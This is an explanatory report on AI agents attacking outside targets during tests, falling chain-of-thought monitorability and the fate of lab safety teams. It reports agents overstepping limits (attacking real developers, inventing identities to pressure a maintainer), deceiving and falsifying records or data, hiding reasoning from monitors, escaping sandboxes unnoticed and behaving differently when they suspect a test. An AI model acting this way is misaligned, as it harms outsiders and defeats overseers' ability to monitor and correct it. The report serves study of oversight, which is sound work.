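While OpenAI was still investigating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on several models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

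In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the news on 4 August.

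No agent escaped in this case. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

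In August, AISI described the evidence on whether the agent thought its targets were fictional as mixed. If it did think so, it had not decided to hurt anyone. AISI later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Apparently it could recognise the harm and still attack, unless it didn't believe what it was told about the target.

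Anthropic initially told Axios that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Its assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), was much blunter and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

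### Other cases, and what a count would mean

Anthropic had reported break-ins from its own testing before AISI published. According to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, Claude had hacked three companies. These appear to be among the cases Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus.

Anthropic also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of an incident involving Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates", and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This is reassuring if models can reliably tell a simulation from reality, but a model that can't may attack a real company after mistaking it for part of a test.

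Axios reported in August that Meta, like Anthropic, had seen agents get out of their test environments. Meta's case is much harder to assess because Axios did not say what the agents did, whether anyone was harmed or what Meta changed.

According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In each, an agent clearly acted against the intentions of its developers or users, which covers much more than break-ins. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times the companies ran their agents, and labs that monitor their models more carefully will find more incidents.

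The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. The Hugging Face case is one incident if we count victims' disclosures and about 700 if we count agents. AISI's 19 actions came from ten runs, and most were part of one agent's sustained effort. METR wants companies to log these events systematically and open the most serious ones to investigation, which would at least tell the public what a company had counted to reach its total.

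### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly run test

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". NPR quotes her as adding that such a takeover would start with the AI company itself. She was comparing the attack with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might alter the test it had to pass. By July, over a thousand agents were running research projects that outlasted any one of them. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a lab. The operation could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work.

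Cotra's interpretation takes into account the cooperation between strangers, the sacrifices and the falsified records, which were the behaviour that surprised people most. Platformer quotes Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that readers would have dismissed the same events in a short story as "too on the nose".

Her percentage is harder to defend, since nobody knows how hard the remaining half is. The agents were trying to pass a test. They showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake or trying to survive beyond the test. Early on 12 July, a large batch of them, including all eleven coordinators, stopped running, and the attack faded. METR doesn't know why they stopped but thinks an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so this was presumably not a deliberate response to it. When Hugging Face locked out the rest,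 one agent treated the error as a service outage and waited. METR also warned that its AI assistants may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Cotra answers that the agents weren't trying hard to deceive people and could easily have done more if they had been.

Others see mainly a security failure. Willison (2026) relays Martin Alderson's argument that Hugging Face is an unusually rich target because it runs so much code from strangers. The test also pushed agents towards cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

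These facts largely explain why the attack happened in that test and not in an ordinary user's chat, but not why so many agents, once they had the opportunity, attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring at this scale, because it would still leave seven of 700 agents, and one was enough to start the message board. But many agents joined because others already had, so seven might never have attracted many more. The fact that this happened in a test is weak reassurance, because labs run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, often without the safeguards that customers get.

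A few people suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That description may be fair, since the statement dwelt on how capable the models were. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first, and in August OpenAI published a list of warnings its staff had missed, which was unlikely to make the company look good.

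OpenAI accepts parts of both readings, calling the attack a "warning shot" about losing control and also blaming missing safeguards. If weak security was the main cause, the changes OpenAI and AISI have made should prevent most repeats. If the main cause was the agents' inclinations, better security will help only until more capable agents find a way around it.

AISI found in October that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at recognising tests.

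## Whether developers can still see what their systems are doing

Developers can struggle to tell a better-behaved model from one that is better at recognising tests. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so developers have to check by experiment. He thinks this ability to check is arguably even more important than the alignment methods. OpenAI has mainly checked by reading the model's chain of thought, a method he says is becoming less reliable.

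### Why the reasoning was worth reading

A language model writes one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of calculation before each one. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, much as most people need paper for long division. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models therefore have to write out some of their reasoning when a task is hard enough. People can usually follow this reasoning because the models learned to write from human text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but this is less dependable because they tend to do it without needing to.

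The reasoning was also fairly candid because developers rewarded only the final result during reinforcement learning, so a model that cheated gained nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. One wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to".

Rewarding models for how their reasoning looks would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what they are doing. If a developer sees a model planning to fake a result and starts penalising any reasoning that mentions faking, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer faking results or by faking them without mentioning it. Faking still earns the reward for a good result, so training may well favour the second option. In both cases the developer would see no mention of faking and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

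Showing the reasoning to customers could also create unintended pressure to change it, because a company would want it to look polite and harmless and might start training it to be so. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from this pressure in the long term. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Hiding the reasoning kept it more useful to OpenAI, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it contained.

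### The warning of July 2025

The paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several organisations outside the frontier labs. They included Pachocki, Evan Hubinger and Shane Legg, as well as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. None of those three worked at OpenAI when the paper came out.

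They called the chain of thought a unique opportunity for safety that might not last. Much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers might start grading the reasoning, directly or by accident. New designs might let models do long calculations without writing anything down. The researchers asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If the reasoning became less informative during training, a developer might even go back to an earlier version.

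They also warned against relying on it too much. When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

### Three reasons it is getting harder

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so they can no longer cleanly separate them from the reasoning they leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

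The last of these may be the hardest to reverse. A company can stop grading a model's reasoning, but it can't easily give up better pretraining, because that improves the model at almost everything. The need to reason in writing, which Korbak and colleagues described, also shrinks as models manage harder tasks without it.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

Three days before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI released Astra and published its own evidence of the problem in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company had Astra carry out tasks, then asked a second model, the monitor, what Astra had done. OpenAI gave the monitor only Astra's reasoning in some runs, only its actions in others, and everything in the rest. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that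 flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they saw only the reasoning or everything. Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote none or almost none. Most of the gap closed when it wrote at length, which suggests that the main problem was missing text rather than misleading text. In some impossible coding tasks, though, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol described it more openly as a way around a restriction.

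Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully, but OpenAI did not find that Astra had any less intent to hide them.

The largest change was in Astra's ability to control its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, the question asked for an official's name and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes no long calculation, so this example does not show that Astra could do the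 same with a hard problem.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task needed written reasoning. The company concluded that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. In some tests, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems and hide what it was doing. A monitor built for these tests, which could see everything, caught nearly every attempt. The company's regular monitoring system did less well and sometimes gave a case too low a priority to alert the security team.

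OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors. This is a fair qualification, since a model that can evade monitors when told to may not try to otherwise. But in some cases Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it had information about the monitor, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done.

Nobody has fully explained the change. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, The Information reported that a new technique for improving performance may also have made the model's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says it did not intend the shorter reasoning. Sydney Von Arx, founder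 of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests suggested that the model was better aligned. In one test, the company re-ran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor was slightly less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. That probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in tests based on actions. For example, on very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

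### The same trend at other labs

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AISI, described how AI systems may become harder to monitor, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, some of them at frontier developers. By December AISI had measurements from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

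*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best previously tested model could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

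AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which don't count as attempts, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the break-outs that required the most complicated steps.

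### When a model suspects a test

As models get better at recognising tests, good test results become weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one test out of 1,000, but never when it recognises the test. If it recognises half of the tests, its rate of misbehaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise, would be two in 1,000. If it recognises 96% of them, the same test result would imply a rate of 25 in 1,000.

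In 96% of the runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI can therefore hardly ever be sure that this thought did not affect the model's behaviour. But a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or believe it and carry on as before, so the share of runs in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test may be lower than 96%.

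In assessing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for that influence inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among the limitations of its assessment that awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

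cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. Without one, readers don't know how far to discount a good result. Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If it did so, awareness would do no harm, but the company would have to measure that too.

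OpenAI partly checked whether Astra behaved better because it suspected a test. In the re-run of OpenAI employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is good evidence that suspicion the models put in writing did not produce the improvement. The check can't rule out unwritten suspicion, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

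Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI, was more cautious. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

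Alarming test results can also be weaker evidence when a model shows awareness that it may be in a test. Astra attacked outside targets in some of AISI's simulated hacking exercises, but its reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear whether it would attack a real company.

### What might replace the chain of thought

Pachocki does not think the difficulties are "necessarily insurmountable". He hopes that a better understanding of how different training goals interact will make the reasoning more informative again. He also wants to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. This draws on interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network, and doesn't depend on what the model writes. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability still needed breakthroughs before developers could rely on it to oversee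 agents. A year later Anthropic was using it to assess a new model. That is progress, though a reading of internal activity is harder for an outsider to check than a sentence in English.

Pachocki also mentions confessions, in which developers train a model to report its own misbehaviour. Simply asking a model is not enough, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

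Developers could also train models to reason in a way that monitors can follow. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made reasoning easier to monitor in several settings, including in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Rewarding a model for being informative is different from rewarding it for looking harmless, though it still seems to go against the advice to leave the reasoning alone. Nobody has yet established how well the gains hold up under further training, or when a model adapts to evade the monitor.

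AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. In September it promised to explain its approach in the coming months. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. That can happen only if developers are willing to wait until they have that confidence, and OpenAI released Astra after finding that monitoring revealed less.

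## What safety teams were given and what became of them

A lab will hold back a dangerous model only if someone has the job of finding the danger and enough standing to be heard. The labs first responded to the fear of losing control by setting up teams for this. To judge how serious a company was about such a team, it helps to know what the team was supposed to do, how much staff and computing power it got, whether it could delay a release, and how long it lasted. OpenAI's teams are unusually easy to follow because the company announced several of them publicly and reporters covered how they ended.

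### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* that it had no way to steer such a system, which it thought could arrive within the decade. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. Other AI systems would help grade work that people found too hard to judge. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its checks caught them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike.

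OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" fixed the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total compute as OpenAI acquired more chips. If OpenAI had five times as much computing power two years later, 20% of the old amount would be 4% of the new. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have left 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points until after July 2026 and still kept its promise.

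Strictly, OpenAI's promise was also for work on the problem, not for the Superalignment team itself. OpenAI called Superalignment its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the promise.

Whatever the promise meant, the team seems to have received less computing power than it was promised. Six sources familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its share came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

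The sources were anonymous and gave no figure for the compute the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage itself is hard to doubt.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, but Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was giving the team too few chips even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was running it, and the boardroom fight explains less of the shortage.

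Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Sutskever's exit is weak evidence about safety, since he had been absent for months after trying to remove his boss. Leike's is much stronger evidence because he wrote that safety had lost out to products, that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and that crucial research was getting harder to do.

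Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They would focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. That is a reasonable way to do research, and Leike has since drawn much of his optimism from tests of current models. But OpenAI had created Superalignment to work on systems that people can't supervise, and testing models that people can still supervise doesn't replace that work. In Kahn's account of the reply, Altman and Brockman also didn't explain the missing computing power.

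The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has spent on aligning superintelligence since 2023. The research plan has outlasted the team. Both Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist still want AI to do much of the alignment research.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment researchers, but that August Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company were left. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". Kokotajlo had left in April, so part of his count presumably came from former colleagues.

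OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, and Brundage worked mostly on policy, including regulation and the control of computing power. When he left, he wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready. In a passage quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he added that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't find this controversial, and that it was a separate question from being on track to be ready in time.

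Brundage said OpenAI was distributing his staff among other teams, according to Fortune (2024). ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that the economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI supported Brundage's decision to do independent research and predicted that he would have a wider impact outside the company, but gave no reason for closing the team.

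The economists could carry on much as before under a chief economist. Judging whether the whole company is ready is harder to divide up, because somebody has to look at all of it. One researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards, telling colleagues that with the team gone, the mission of safe AGI was easier to pursue from outside.

The Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of a disbanded safety team than its name suggests. Altman announced it in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge, and OpenAI had closed it by February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it had seven employees and that its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor.

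TechCrunch's story on the closure exists in two versions. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cites OpenAI's own description of the team as working to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The version quoted by Ftrain says the team communicated the company's mission to the public and to its own staff, which fits Platformer's account better. If that version is right, OpenAI lost a small group that explained and defended its purpose rather than researchers who work on control. The loss may still matter for the company's culture.

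OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the seven people to other roles, and Achiam became "chief futurist". The news came out the same week that Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted, however, that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage.

### Preparedness, and what OpenAI has now

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its leadership changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to another research project, and two other executives took over, according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. The company said Madry would have a bigger role in research. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness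 in December 2025. The new head would be part of a larger group called Safety Systems, run tests for dangerous abilities and help set risk thresholds.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who was already head of alignment. In a memo seen by WIRED, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave as one reason that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training. He also wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

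The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the story and added OpenAI's denial the next day. The newspaper and OpenAI largely agree on the facts. Separate people are now responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says this is still the Preparedness team, and that its leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

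Constantin had originally concluded that no single team could now see the whole picture. Jain presumably can, if everyone reports to her, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. In its reply, OpenAI said that somebody is in charge of the risks from AI self-improvement, which is the important detail for loss of control. It did not say how many people work on those risks or how much computing power they have.

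Several other people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. OpenAI's former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer were also leaving that month, which suggests that the company was not singling out safety staff. One source called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.

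By November OpenAI was describing its safety work by the stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. An outsider can check some of those measures, but would find it much harder to tell from them whether the people in charge of a measure can insist on it when a launch is late.

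### Who could say no

Superalignment was a research team, and OpenAI's announcement gave it no say over releases. The people who tested finished models had more influence in principle, but sometimes very little time. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. A team that finds a serious fault near the end of such a short period can fix it before launch only if someone agrees to a delay.

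Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and neither the advisory group nor the teams beneath it can stop a release if the leadership disagrees.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them, and its authority extends to the for-profit company. OpenAI says that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Fortune (2025) reported that state regulators made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. The OpenAI Foundation says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since joined the committee.

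On paper, the committee has more power than any of the closed teams had, and its members do not need OpenAI to hit a launch date. But company leaders brief it on the safety tests, and if they leave out a result they consider unimportant, the committee may never learn that there was a reason to delay a launch. It therefore still depends on safety staff who will speak up and who can reach it without going through the executives they disagree with.

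### Teams at the other labs

OpenAI may look worse than its rivals partly because it made a promise that people could check. A lab that never promised its safety researchers a specific share of its computing power could give them less than Superalignment got without drawing reports of a broken promise.

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, Samuel Marks leads a team that works on overseeing models, and Leike continues the work he began at OpenAI. Sharma led the Safeguards Research team until February 2026, but one leader's departure doesn't show what became of the team. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan leads AI safety and alignment.

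The two companies have people in charge of alignment, several of whom have spoken publicly about the danger. Their titles don't show how many researchers work under them, what share of the chips they get, or whether they could delay a model the company wanted to sell. Anthropic delayed pretraining a model by six weeks, partly for the sake of alignment. This shows that such concerns can affect its schedule, but not who had the power to insist on the delay.

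Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February, but their departures do not show whether xAI had a safety team or what that team could do. A fair comparison of xAI, Meta or Microsoft with OpenAI would require knowing who runs safety at each company, whom that person reports to, and how many staff and chips they have. Counting closed safety teams would be misleading because it would leave out companies that never set one up.

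### Lost independence, or safety built into research

When a lab disbands a safety team and reassigns its members, critics tend to assume that the company has weakened its safety work. The company usually replies that the work is now part of everyone's job. Either can be true, and the announcement alone is not enough to tell which.

Chen's argument for merging safety with research has merit. Many of the decisions that determine how a model behaves are made during training, and a separate team that first sees the model a few days before launch can do little about them. The attack on Hugging Face also somewhat supports the argument, because safety staff who worked alongside the researchers might have understood sooner what the agents' message board meant.

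But somebody also has to be willing to interrupt the work, and the staff on call who found out about a message board in June saw no need to stop the test. Critics cited by The Next Web say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Suppose a safety researcher wants two more weeks of tests on a model due for release on Monday. If safety is separate, her boss can take the dispute to the chief executive, and the people who want to launch have to argue their side. A boss in charge of both safety and research can settle it without anyone higher up hearing about it. Glaese's background in alignment makes her more likely than most to take the researcher's side, but the arrangement will remain if somebody else takes her job.

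A few facts would help to tell the two readings apart. The simplest is what the reassigned people are doing a year later. The company has probably moved the work if most of a closed team still works on safety, and has probably lost it if most have left or are improving products. Computing power is scarce, so the share that goes to safety research before and after the change would show whether the company backs the work. A record of when safety staff objected to a training run or a release, and who won, would help too. The company has a problem if they never win, and might have one if they never object.

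On this evidence, the closure of Superalignment looks much more like a loss than a reorganisation. The team's requests for chips were failing before it closed, as one of its leaders said publicly, and by Kokotajlo's count nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff left within the year. The 2026 merger is harder to judge. OpenAI has paused some training since then, so the new structure doesn't prevent pauses, but this one followed an attack that had publicly embarrassed the company. A better test would be whether OpenAI delays work over a danger that only its own staff know about.

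Outside assessors could collect some of the missing facts. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessors publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It also recommends that they start by assessing the monitoring of agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

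Neither list includes the safety teams' budget or authority among its main subjects. An assessor who can talk to staff might still learn about both, if staff feel free to answer after the October dismissals.

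## Whether written safety policies have held developers back

A safety researcher who wants a launch delayed has a stronger case if the company has already put in writing that such a model must wait. A safety framework is meant to provide that rule by having the company decide what it would consider too dangerous while the danger is still hypothetical and no product depends on the answer. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports twelve such policies and lists conditions for halting development among the elements they tend to share.

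Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, so neither a delay nor a revision is enough to prove whether a policy worked. The order of events is better evidence. If the rule came first and the company then made a sacrifice it probably wouldn't have made otherwise, the policy changed a decision. If the company decided first and then adjusted the rule, it was fitting the policy to its decision, although the new rule may still be an improvement.

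### How a test becomes a decision

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, identifies abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

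OpenAI then runs automated tests, having decided in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Outside experts may examine the model more closely. The Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who recommend safeguards, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

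Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards against severe harm before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The development rule matters more for loss of control, because a model can break out of a test or sabotage research long before any customer uses it.

The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms. The people who judge whether a model is too dangerous therefore mostly answer to the chief executive, who would have to explain a missed launch to investors.

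The standard for safeguards gives OpenAI the most discretion, because they have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and still protect its own model better than the rival does.

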